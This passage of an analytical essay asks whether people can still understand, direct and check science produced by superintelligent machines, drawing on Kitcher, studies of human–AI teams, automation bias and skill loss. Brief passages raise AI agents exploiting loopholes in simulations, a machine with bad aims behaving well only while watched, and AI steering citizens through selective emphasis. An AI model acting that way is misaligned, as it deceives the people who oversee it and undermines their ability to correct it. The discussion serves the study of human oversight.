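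Simple arithmetic puts a ceiling on that share. Let H be the number of hours a year that experts can spend on understanding new results, R the number of verified results that arrive each year, and h the average number of hours it takes to understand each result they study. They can study at most H/h results, so:

share understood ≤ H / (R × h)

If the right-hand side is more than 1, the experts have time for everything.

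In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, as Retraction Watch reported. The mathematician Christina Pagel writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that just under half of OpenAI's results came with Lean proofs and that few people, if any, fully understand them. If a mathematician needed 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, to understand each manuscript well enough to explain and defend its result, all 722 would take one person 144,400 hours, or about 80 years.

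For a whole profession, that is manageable. If 8,000 mathematicians each set aside 500 hours a year, they would have 4 million hours, enough for 20,000 results. The October release would use up less than 4% of their time. The trouble starts when machines produce much more than that. With the same 4 million hours, the ceiling on the share understood would be:

| Results per year | 200 hours each | 20 hours each | 2 hours each |
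|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200,000 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000,000 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 20,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

These inputs are assumptions, but R is much easier to increase than H. The owner of a machine can get more results by buying more computers, whereas a new mathematician takes years to train. If R doubled every year while H and h stayed the same, the ceiling would halve every year.

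The ceiling is too high in one respect, because it is based on counting a result as understood once one person has studied it. A finding that only one person can explain is easily lost, and nobody else can tell whether that person is mistaken. If three people had to study each result, the profession could absorb only about 6,700 a year. It would also have to spend some of its time teaching older results to new members.

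In another respect the ceiling is too pessimistic, because it assumes that every result has to be understood from scratch. A hundred theorems may all follow from one idea, so that the first takes 200 hours to understand and the rest take an afternoon each. Mathematicians who studied ideas rather than individual theorems could get through far more results. They could also skip many of them, since nobody needs to understand every minor variation on a known inequality.

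Outside mathematics, R is likely to grow more slowly. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026) argues that the cost of producing hypotheses is approaching zero, but that testing them in the physical world will probably stay expensive without major investment in scientific infrastructure. For example, computers can already predict millions of new crystal structures, but confirming them takes a lot of computation and laboratory work. Drug trials need volunteers, and the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect faster progress in fields where a computer can check the results.

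If a superintelligence makes discoveries faster than people can understand them, the backlog will be worst in mathematics and other formal fields, where results don't have to wait for physical tests. A new drug can spend a decade in testing, which gives pharmacologists time to work out what it does. A superintelligence might speed up testing with better robots and simulations, but it couldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for ten years.

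### Two proofs too long to read

How long people need to follow a result depends heavily on whether they know the plan behind it. The proof of the four-colour theorem contains more cases than anyone could survey, but its plan is short. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. Appel and Haken drew up a list of local arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in this smallest map. They showed, for each arrangement, that a map containing it can need five colours only if some smaller map does too. That contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colours.

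The computer mainly checked the arrangements. A reader who understands how the program checks one loses little by skipping the rest, which helps explain why mathematicians came to accept the proof.

The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much harder to follow. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that its 175,187 files contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge drafted a prose version with Claude, but it exceeded 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. He writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and Maier concludes that nobody can explain it in full. Pagel calls this an "extraction problem". The proof almost certainly contains new connections between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are.

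The difficulty is less than the number of lines suggests. Anthropic also used Claude to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and it came to 13 million lines even though mathematicians had understood the theorem's proof for decades. A Lean proof must include every obvious step that a human author would leave out, and only a tiny fraction of existing mathematics had already been formalized.

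The length of the prose version is more worrying. Someone who read ten pages a day for 250 days a year would need a century to finish it. At eight hours a day, that is 200,000 hours, a thousand times the figure assumed for an ordinary result. Twenty such proofs a year would take up all the time of the imagined 8,000 mathematicians. A hundred specialists could divide one proof among themselves and finish it in a year. Heidari and Mohseni's definition would count this as understanding, as long as the specialists could together check and contest the whole proof.

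Mathematicians will more likely look for a shorter proof. Alpöge expects the argument to become massively simpler. He can already outline its plan, though that is far short of being able to defend each part of it. The plan derives from Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems by using polynomials that vanish to a high degree at chosen points. The whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this kind of vanishing. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it through a long chain of constructions called theta lifts.

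Other people have started to map the proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive web page, shows each file as a rectangle and uses a program to guess its field of mathematics. The guesses match a language model's reading of the files only about half the time. The Lean and Mathlib communities were still looking forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas when they certified it.

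Appel and Haken planned their proof of the four-color theorem and used a computer for the routine checking. With the Riemann proof, mathematicians have the routine steps but must work out most of the plan themselves. A superintelligence working alone would regularly leave people in this position unless someone asked it to explain its reasoning.

### How far explanation could help

Machines can already do some of the explaining. When Claude found an earlier result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, it also wrote the result up as a paper, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians worked to understand it and relate it to what was known. A superintelligence could do much more, such as searching for shorter proofs, grouping results by shared ideas, and fitting each lesson to what its reader already knows.

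In mathematics, readers would have some protection against an attractive but wrong explanation, because they could have the simplified proof checked in Lean. There is no equivalent check for an explanation of why a drug works. Pharmacologists could use the explanation to predict the result of a new experiment and then run it, but they would again face the cost of physical testing.

If explanation cut the time per result from 200 hours to 20, the same mathematicians could understand ten times as many results. But machines that explain better would probably also discover faster, and the understood share falls whenever R grows faster than h shrinks. There is also a limit to how far h can shrink, because readers still have to rebuild the argument in their own minds. Help from a machine can even hinder this. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library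 with AI assistance later understood it less well than those who learned without it, and did not save significant time.

With good teaching, people could understand more science every year than any earlier generation did, even as they understood a smaller share of what machines had found.

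## Who chooses the questions and judges the answers

If people can study only a small share of what machines discover, someone has to choose that share. Someone also has to decide what the machines work on, because even a superintelligence can't investigate everything at once. Heidari and Mohseni hold that accountable people should keep making these choices and judging what findings mean for human ends. They call this human direction.

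### Why some truths matter more than others

A machine could measure every pebble on a beach to the nearest micrometre, and each measurement would be new and true, but hardly anyone would want them. In *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that the aim of inquiry is significant truth and that significance depends on context. The Carnegie Council's review of the book, also titled *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, reports his comparison with maps, which reveal the interests of the societies that make them. A road map and a geological map of the same valley can both be accurate, and the valley itself doesn't determine which one people should draw.

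Kitcher doesn't want a simple majority vote to settle what is significant, because voters who know little about the options would neglect important questions. He compares a good decision to a family's choice of how to spend an evening together, in which everyone learns about the options and about what the others want. For science he imagines an ideal version of that conversation:

1. Deliberators who represent the viewpoints in a society learn why each line of research might matter, and revise their preferences.
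2. They explain these preferences to one another and draw up a shared list of the outcomes they want, with a weight for each. They vote if they can't agree.
3. Experts estimate how likely each project is to produce those outcomes.
4. A disinterested arbitrator works out the best research agenda for each possible budget.
5. The deliberators choose a budget and an agenda.

The deliberators also set moral limits on research methods. They deliberate again when results arrive, since a discovery can change what people want to do with it. Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" when it matches what they would choose.

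A superintelligence could do much of this work. It could teach the deliberators, replace the experts and do the arbitrator's arithmetic. In the simplest case, the arbitrator picks the agenda *a* with the highest expected value:

EV(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*)

Here *p* is the probability that the agenda produces outcome *o*, and *u* is the weight the deliberators gave that outcome. Suppose the budget covers one of two programmes. One has a 60% chance of finding a treatment for chronic back pain, and the other has a 20% chance of revealing what dark matter is. The first programme ranks higher if the deliberators weight both outcomes equally, but the second ranks higher if they care more than three times as much about dark matter. A better machine can improve the two percentages, but the weights can't come from physics or medicine.

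This argument assumes that the weights come from people's preferences. Kitcher considers the rival view that some ends are worthy whatever anyone prefers. He doubts it because he finds it hard to separate what is good for a person from what she prefers on reflection, but he doesn't claim to have refuted it. If the rival view is right, a superintelligence might be better than people at discovering the weights. Even then, someone could support human direction by counting self-government among the objective values.

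### Setting value in mathematics

Pure mathematics is a useful case because most theorems have no direct practical application. Mark Braverman (2026) writes in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that mathematicians long judged a result's value mostly by whether it brought an established goal closer or overcame a notorious obstacle. Now that machines can overcome such obstacles on demand, this test no longer works, and mathematicians have to decide openly what counts as good research.

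How much people would have left to decide depends on what progress in mathematics consists of. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts two models. In the checklist model, mathematics advances by solving a list of major problems. Machines could finish the list, leaving people nothing to choose. In the generative encounter model, progress is open-ended and depends on a continuing negotiation over human purposes, so people would have to keep choosing.

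Braverman argues that part of mathematicians' job is to change what they value when machines succeed, though outsiders may accuse them of moving the goalposts. Appraisers would rightly lower the value of gold if somebody learned to make it cheaply, and mathematicians can likewise revise the value of a proof. He says this is "not a technical contest". People can use AI to explore and evaluate questions, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*", because humans are the ultimate reference point.

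This is plainly true in one sense, because nobody can care about something on another person's behalf. But a machine could know what mathematicians care about better than they do, or persuade them to care about something else. Their interests could also be the standard for research without their having a say in it, just as a suit is made to fit a customer's body but the tailor does the measuring.

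### A machine that predicts the choice

A machine that could predict exactly what research people would choose, if they had all the relevant information and time to reflect, could start that research without waiting for them to deliberate. It might also serve the public better than current practice, since scientists and funders choose most questions with little input from the people affected. Kitcher points out that one reason for sequencing the human genome was to prevent the birth of children with devastating genetic diseases, while about a million American children were living with toxic levels of lead and no programme existed to clean up their homes.

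Heidari and Mohseni cite Kitcher for the view that affected people settle what is significant by deliberating. But Kitcher's standard supports the other side. He writes that a well-ordered science need not hold the discussions he describes, only match their outcomes, and he thinks a real discussion across the whole population would probably be a very bad idea. Cristian Larroulet Philippi, in *Well-Ordered Science*, objects that the imaginary deliberators' answers can't serve as a benchmark because nobody can know what they would say, though a perfect predictor would remove that difficulty.

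Heidari and Mohseni reply that people form their values partly by deliberating, so values are not fixed facts to be discovered. Even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, they say, announcing the winner would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and vote. They argue that research priorities likewise have authority only if the community chooses them.

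Even if the machine can predict how people would form their values through deliberation, including every change of mind, its prediction does not change their minds. Suppose that after a year of discussion citizens would rank research on soil microbes above a mission to Mars. If the machine starts the soil programme tomorrow, it acts on opinions that nobody holds yet. Citizens who ask why would have to trust its prediction of what they would conclude after deliberating.

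It is also unclear what the machine should predict. Imagine that three equal groups rank three programmes as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Cancer | Fusion | Oceans |
| Group 2 | Fusion | Oceans | Cancer |
| Group 3 | Oceans | Cancer | Fusion |

Two-thirds of the public prefer the cancer research programme to the fusion one, two-thirds prefer fusion to oceans, and two-thirds prefer oceans to cancer. If they vote on two programmes and then pit the winner against the third, the third always wins. So there is no fact about what they would choose until someone sets the procedure. Kitcher cites a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow and acknowledges that his own procedure could give strange results in some cases. A predictor could report the outcome under every procedure, but people would still have to agree on which one to use.

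The election analogy depends on why elections matter. Arnon Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, asks whether the usual arguments for democracy would support following a hypothetical vote. One argument is that voting tends to pick good policies. Keren observes that if people could get equally good policies by working out how an ideal vote would go, that would be a powerful argument against holding real votes. Other arguments appeal to self-government, or to the way taking part improves citizens' characters, and a hypothetical vote provides neither. Keren is discussing Kitcher's ideal, but his reasoning also applies to a machine that predicts votes perfectly. People who value elections only for their results should accept the machine's announcement, so the analogy can persuade only those who also value governing themselves.

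Medicine has a similar dispute on a smaller scale. Researchers have proposed programs that predict which treatment an unconscious patient would want. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that doctors should follow the wishes of adults who can still decide for themselves, and should be guided by what the patient would have chosen when an adult has lost that capacity. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* reports the criticism that such programs reconstruct a patient's likely preferences but do not express her will. A survey of German doctors, *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, separates two ideas of autonomy. Prediction can serve autonomy as authenticity, which requires a decision to fit the patient's preferences, but not autonomy as sovereignty, which requires the patient to make the decision herself.

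Most people would expect even a doctor with a perfect predictor to ask a patient who was awake, which supports Heidari and Mohseni's view. The comparison is weaker for research, because a patient has special authority over her own body, whereas a citizen has one vote among millions on a research budget and may lose.

Apart from the value of self-government, voting also lets citizens see more easily how their preferences are counted. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that one person, one vote makes people's equality concrete and transparent, while an AI system weighs preferences in ways that are hard to interpret. Even if an AI system predicted preferences perfectly, citizens would need a way to verify this and to know that nobody had tampered with the system. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studied AI agents that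 could vote on behalf of the citizens who control them, and found that language models predicted preferences more accurately for participants who were younger, liberal and more educated.

### Large decisions and small ones

Heidari and Mohseni accept that full deliberation takes a lot of time and effort, and that communities, like legislatures, reserve it for important decisions. They include research priorities and the meaning of major findings among those decisions. People can delegate many routine choices, such as which enzyme a laboratory should test next, as long as they keep setting the standards and can still say no.

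The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, gives a way to tell which choices are worth keeping. He describes several reasons for wanting an outcome to depend on one's own choice:

- **Predictive value.** A diner who orders for herself will probably get a meal she likes. At an exotic restaurant she might do better to let knowledgeable friends order.
- **Demonstrative value.** A husband wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would choose better, because the present then reflects his feelings for her.
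- **Symbolic value.** Where people normally choose for themselves, someone who has no choice may seem less competent than others.

A perfect predictor would eliminate only the predictive value of choosing for oneself. Choosing an enzyme has almost no other value, so people lose little by delegating it. But whether to spend a generation's money on ageing or on the search for life elsewhere reflects something of what a society cares about, and citizens may want to decide that themselves. The symbolic value of choosing is less secure, because if machines chose better than everyone, nobody would look inferior to a neighbour for letting them choose.

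However, small choices can add up to a large one. A machine that decides thousands of times which odd result to follow up could redirect a whole field without anyone facing a major decision. Kitcher describes how early choices can lock in later ones. In an example he admits is controversial, he supposes that women would have preferred a contraceptive pill for men but that research began with one for women. That head start made the women's pill cheaper and safer than a new male pill was likely to be, so women might keep choosing it even though they would have preferred a male pill at equal cost. People who delegated the routine choices would therefore need to review where those choices were leading, rather than wait for the machine to flag a decision as important.

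### Scientists or citizens

Even if people should choose the questions, those people don't have to be scientists. Kitcher thinks rich democracies mostly leave research agendas to scientists and those who pay for the work. He hopes for a system where representatives of society's various perspectives decide after experts have taught them about the options. He concedes that sociologists don't yet know enough to show that this would work better.

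The physicist David Goodstein prefers the existing system. He writes in a comment for *American Scientist* that some scientists have an instinct for the most important questions, and that the system tends to find and fund those scientists. This argument no longer favours scientists under superintelligence. A superintelligence would be better at seeing which questions will lead somewhere, if that is what the instinct is. If the instinct is instead a sense of what people ought to care about, scientists have no obvious advantage over other people.

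Keren suggests another reason to give scientists extra weight, based on their interests. Some truths have no foreseeable use and are worth knowing only for their own sake. The choice among them matters most to the people who spend their lives pursuing them, so a utilitarian would give those people more say. This reason could still apply once machines are better at science, if some people were still devoted to the questions. It would not extend to research with practical consequences for everyone else.

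Heidari and Mohseni propose that the public and its institutions set the goals and uses of research, while researchers control hypotheses, methods and interpretations. They admit that the boundary is blurred, because deciding how much evidence is enough involves judging how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, a machine might estimate a 3% chance that a food additive harms children. That estimate may be the best available, but whether 3% is high enough to ban the additive depends on how parents and manufacturers weigh the risk against the benefits.

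Citizens would still need someone to explain the science, and whoever explains it has influence. Kitcher describes how advocates of the genome project stressed medical breakthroughs to Congress, although most scientists' deeper motive was to understand basic biology. A superintelligence could steer citizens far more skilfully, perhaps just by choosing what to emphasise. Human scientists who could question its explanations from their own knowledge would offer some protection, which is one reason to maintain human skill.

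### Decisions and rubber stamps

A committee can have formal authority over research and still decide almost nothing. Suppose a machine screens 10,000 projects and gives the committee a ranked list of the best ten, with a persuasive case for each. It has already ruled out 99.9% of the options, by criteria the members may not know. If they always approve the top project, they contribute little to the decision beyond signing off on it.

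Many people expect scientists to keep the job of choosing what to research. In *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, Tan (2025) argues that as AI takes over production, scientists will become selectors and evaluators. Choosing what deserves limited money and attention involves values, and an AI can't be accountable for the choice. Tan helped build IdeaHub, a website where scientists rate research ideas from both people and machines. They can also add their own ideas and pursue ones that others have ignored, so they aren't limited to the machine's list. But the plan only works if scientists can judge the ideas, and a superintelligence might propose projects that would take a person months to assess.

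Seeing the machine's answer first can also distort judgment. Heidari and Mohseni cite research on mammography as evidence that an AI's suggestion anchors a person's own reading, and advise researchers to form their own interpretation before asking for the machine's. They acknowledge that outside supervised settings nobody can see whether researchers do this, or whether someone really "chose" a hypothesis that an AI ranked first.

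Counting how often people agree with the machine wouldn't reveal much about who is choosing. A machine that accurately modelled a committee's values would put the committee's favourite project first, so the members might approve 99 proposals out of 100 after careful thought. Their responses to proposals they ought to reject would be more informative. An institution could warn the members that some proposals would conflict with their stated priorities, then include a few and count how many they approved.

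Approval is a decision when the people who give it have reasons, real power to refuse, and enough knowledge to use that power. Heidari and Mohseni ask for stated reasons and real authority to reject proposals. They also want people to set the standards for judging proposals and to override the machine openly, so that others can contest these choices.

Each condition is easy to meet on paper. The machine can supply the reasons for its proposal, and a member who repeats them is only speaking for the machine. It's a better sign if she can answer a question that the machine's summary doesn't cover, or say what would have changed her mind. The power to refuse is worth little if a refusal costs the laboratory a year's funding, or if the machine submits the same project under another name. Members must also be free to refuse a good project by mistake. Heidari and Mohseni accept that human judgment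 can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests.

A committee could choose between research programmes without knowing as much as the machine, if it had an honest account of what each would probably achieve and which others the machine had left out. Similarly, a patient who understands that one treatment offers a longer life and another fewer side effects can choose between them without knowing how to perform either.

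### Learning to judge by doing research

Braverman thinks mathematicians learn to choose well by doing mathematics. He says their years of training were not wasted, even if their old job is gone, because the training gave them the judgment they need now. He also holds that a community can be a credible reference point only when plenty of people are doing the work.

This is probably truer in some fields than in others. People with a chronic illness can say whether they would rather have less pain or a longer life, and laboratory experience would add little to their answer. In pure mathematics, though, a question often matters because it connects to other questions in ways outsiders can't see. Someone who has never studied prime numbers would struggle to say why the zeros of the Riemann zeta function deserve a century of study.

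But understanding those connections may not require original research. A restaurant critic needs to have eaten widely but doesn't need to be a chef. Similarly, someone who had worked through many proofs might judge new questions well without having proved anything new. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that the profession should value understanding, judgment and vision more and publication records less. They recommend basing hiring partly on talks, discussion and oral examinations, where mathematicians can show judgment even if they have no new theorem to present.

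Superior machines would also take over part of what researchers now learn from experience. A good supervisor can predict which problems a student could solve in three years, but a machine would predict this better. That leaves taste, a sense of which answers would be worth having. Braverman offers no evidence that people who do research have better taste than people who only study it closely, although it's plausible that struggling with a problem changes what a person finds interesting.

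If he is right, people have a reason to keep doing serious mathematics even when nobody needs their theorems. The reason is strongest when mathematicians choose questions for themselves. When they ask the public to pay for a machine's time, they also have to explain why people who don't share their taste should care about the answer.

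## Human skill as a check and a reserve

By doing science, people might keep a sense of which questions matter and the ability to cope when machines go wrong. Suppose the oracle's vaccine works for ten years and then starts to damage the hearts of a few patients. Immunologists who understood the vaccine might suspect it, find the cause and propose a change. If nobody understood it, people could only ask the oracle, which had already missed the problem.

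Heidari and Mohseni call this the instrumental rationale for human understanding, and it would apply even if understanding had no value in itself. People who understand the science they rely on can notice errors in it, object when machines pursue an aim they don't share, and carry on if the machines fail or someone takes them away. A machine could be safe in one of these respects but not the others. An accurate machine might serve the wrong aim, and even one with the right aim would stop in a power cut.

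### Gradual disempowerment

Heidari and Mohseni draw here on a theory of how people could lose control of their societies without any machine seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human labour and thought. This dependence may protect people more than their votes do. A government funded by workers' taxes has a reason to educate them, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire. States funded by oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens.

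If machines replaced the workers, officials and soldiers, that protection would disappear. This could happen without anyone intending it, because companies and countries that kept slower humans in charge would fall behind, so most would come under pressure to hand over more decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues focus on the economy, culture and the state, but they mention that a similar argument could apply to research. Today a company that wants to hide a drug's dangers needs scientists to cooperate, and one of them may refuse or call a journalist. If machines did all the research, the company wouldn't have to persuade anyone. As one remedy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to produce work that people can understand, so that people can still make sense of fields such as law and science on their own.

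But understanding would restore only part of what people had lost. A chemist who understands a dangerous project can warn others, but if the project doesn't need her, she can't stop it by resigning. Her skill protects the public only if she, or someone who listens to her, has the power to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues expect such powers to be hard to keep, because restricting AI means giving up some of its benefits, and the more people give up, the stronger their incentive to get round the restrictions.

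*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises theories of this kind for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. Any question about what to do after superintelligence already assumes that AI will have improved. It is much less certain that people would give up their influence, since they could see some of the changes coming.

### When the argument weakens

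Heidari and Mohseni concede that the instrumental argument weakens once people can verify that the machines are reliable and share human aims. They think a good record isn't enough, because a machine that has been accurate so far may fail in a new field. They want a check that doesn't depend entirely on the systems being checked, and they think that for now this requires people who understand the science.

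But some checks need very little understanding of the thing being checked. A clinical trial can establish that a vaccine prevents a disease even if nobody knows how the vaccine works. Similarly, a proof checker such as Lean can verify a mathematical proof that nobody understands. Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI scientists will still need physical experiments, partly because automated agents are good at finding loopholes in simulations, where a design can score well without doing what its makers wanted. People would have to understand the trial or the proof checker, but that is far easier than understanding everything it checks.

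Every independent check of this kind reduces the amount of science that people have to understand for safety. The science they still have to understand is mostly what they can't test in time. A two-year trial won't reveal a harm that takes twenty years to appear, and nobody can test a plan to cool the Earth at full scale without carrying it out. In these cases, someone who understands the mechanism may see a reason to worry before the evidence arrives. A machine's aims are also hard to test, because a machine with bad aims could behave well for as long as people were watching.

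Even if a machine were fully proven to be accurate and to have good aims, people would still have a reason to keep human skill in reserve, because a war, a trade embargo or the owner's bankruptcy could cut them off from the machine.

### Whether a weaker checker helps

A person can sometimes check an answer that she would have struggled to find. Finding the two primes that multiply to give 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Much of science can't be checked this easily, and a checker who knows less than the machine will sometimes reject good results.

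Let *e* be the share of the machine's results that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the checker detects, and *f* the share of correct results that she wrongly rejects. Suppose that she has the final say, that a justified rejection always leads to the right answer, and that a mistaken one replaces a right answer with a wrong one. She reduces the number of errors only if:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

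A human checker can add more errors than she removes. Suppose a machine is wrong once in 100 results, and the checker detects half of its errors but also rejects 2% of its correct results. Out of 10,000 results, she removes 50 errors and adds 198, raising the total from 100 to 248. The more accurate the machine becomes, the rarer her false rejections must be for her to help.

The result is different if she can only raise an alarm that prompts an independent experiment. Of her 248 alarms, 50 would expose real errors. The other 198 would waste some laboratory time, which is acceptable if the errors could kill people. So a weaker checker may be worth having even when it would be a mistake to let her overrule the machine on matters of fact.

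Most experiments on people working with AI have given people the final say. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences in performance in standard deviations, as Hedges' *g*, so that tasks with different scoring systems can be compared.

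On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments, with the same AI accuracy, illustrate this:

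| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference on average.

The AI systems in these experiments are now far out of date, but the finding concerns relative ability, and a superintelligence would be better than people at every task, as the AI was with the hotel reviews. Part of a checker's job is to prevent rare disasters, but the experiments scored average performance on the chosen task. A person who prevented a disaster but slightly lowered overall accuracy would have counted as a failure.

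Later work is somewhat more encouraging. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical experiment consisted of one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback. When people received explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people received both, the combination tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

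People who get feedback from working with a much better machine may learn to agree with it. In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow people from trial to trial, they found that people learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. That improves the joint score, but people who always agree with the machine no longer provide a check on it.

### Experts who defer to the machine

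A checker is also less use if the machine's answer anchors her own, as Heidari and Mohseni fear on the strength of a mammography study. Psychologists call the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested it on 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. The radiologists' task was to assign each image a category on the standard scale for breast imaging, and the table gives the share they rated correctly:

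| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right after a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and so often wrong. But the radiologists' experience clearly mattered.

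Experience mattered more in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had wrongly marked harmless features as aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in an artery. Without AI, inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, as did very experienced readers. When shown the AI's false alarms, the inexperienced readers did so in only 7 of 30 readings, while the very experienced readers stayed at 19. Testing the readers only without AI would have missed this difference.

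Nine readers are too few to prove much, and the two experiments gave different results on how well experience protects people. Together they suggest that a useful checker needs enough practice to form her own view, as well as enough knowledge to follow the machine's answer.

Superintelligence would make that practice harder to get. Dratsch's radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in almost a third of the later cases. If a machine erred once in 10,000 cases, a checker might work for years without finding an error, and she would have little reason to stay alert. RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* reports Dratsch's advice that people should feel accountable for their own decisions and learn how the system reasons. Airports address the same problem more directly by inserting images of fictitious weapons into luggage X-rays, so that screeners regularly have something to find.

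### How a field loses its skill

A profession can lose its skill even if none of its members forget how to do the job. Suppose a field has 4,000 experts, spread evenly over 40-year careers, and stops training new ones. About 100 retire each year. After 20 years, 2,000 are left and the youngest is in mid-career. After 40 years there are none. If machines do most of the work, the field's output may rise throughout.

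*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) uses the term "stock–formation gap" for a blind spot in records of how people use AI at work. These records capture the use of skills people already have (the stock), but not whether newcomers are acquiring any (the formation). Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper claims only that the usual data could fail to show an erosion of learning across society, not that AI has already caused one.

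Human skill can start to decline before machines are good enough to take over. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop developing skills that they expect machines to replace. A student who expects AI to surpass radiologists by the time she qualifies may choose another career. If enough students did this, there would be a shortage of radiologists, which would make it more urgent to automate the work.

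A programming experiment cited by Heidari and Mohseni suggests that people can also complete training without learning much. In that experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

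The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%, or two grade points (Cohen's *d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster, because some members spent several minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a person would most need to check a machine's code. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI and only one with it, so Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned from fixing its own mistakes.

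How people used the assistant seemed to make a big difference. The four participants who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average, against 23 for the group without AI, but scored only 39% on the quiz. Participants who asked about concepts or for explanations of the code averaged 65% or more. These subgroups had between two and seven people each. Participants also chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more whatever tool they had. The experiment lasted about an hour, whereas scientists build their skills over years.

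A much larger experiment points the same way. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied mathematics lessons at a high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Some practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the later test. Students with the hint version solved 127% more practice problems and did as well on the test as those without AI.

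FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as further evidence that students use AI to skip the effort that learning requires, but not as conclusive about how much harm this does. Better machines might make this more tempting, since their answers would nearly always be right. They might also be far better tutors than the 2023 version that gave hints. So superintelligence needn't destroy human skill, but people would have to set it up to teach and accept slower work from learners.

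### Practising on solved problems

How much skill people need in reserve depends on what they are preparing for. If the machines stopped for a week, most research could wait. If they stopped for good, the urgent task would be to keep existing technology running, and discovery would matter later. At first, an engineer who could operate a vaccine factory would be more useful than an immunologist who could design the next vaccine. Heidari and Mohseni also consider the extreme case, in which human survival depends on the ability to rebuild or replace the systems society relies on.

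A second machine would often be a better reserve than people, as a backup generator is for a hospital that loses power. Human skill is most useful as a reserve against failures that affect all the machines at once, because a spare machine would not help then. Such failures may be unlikely, but they could include a fault that all the machines inherited from a common design, or a crisis in which nobody knows which machine to trust.

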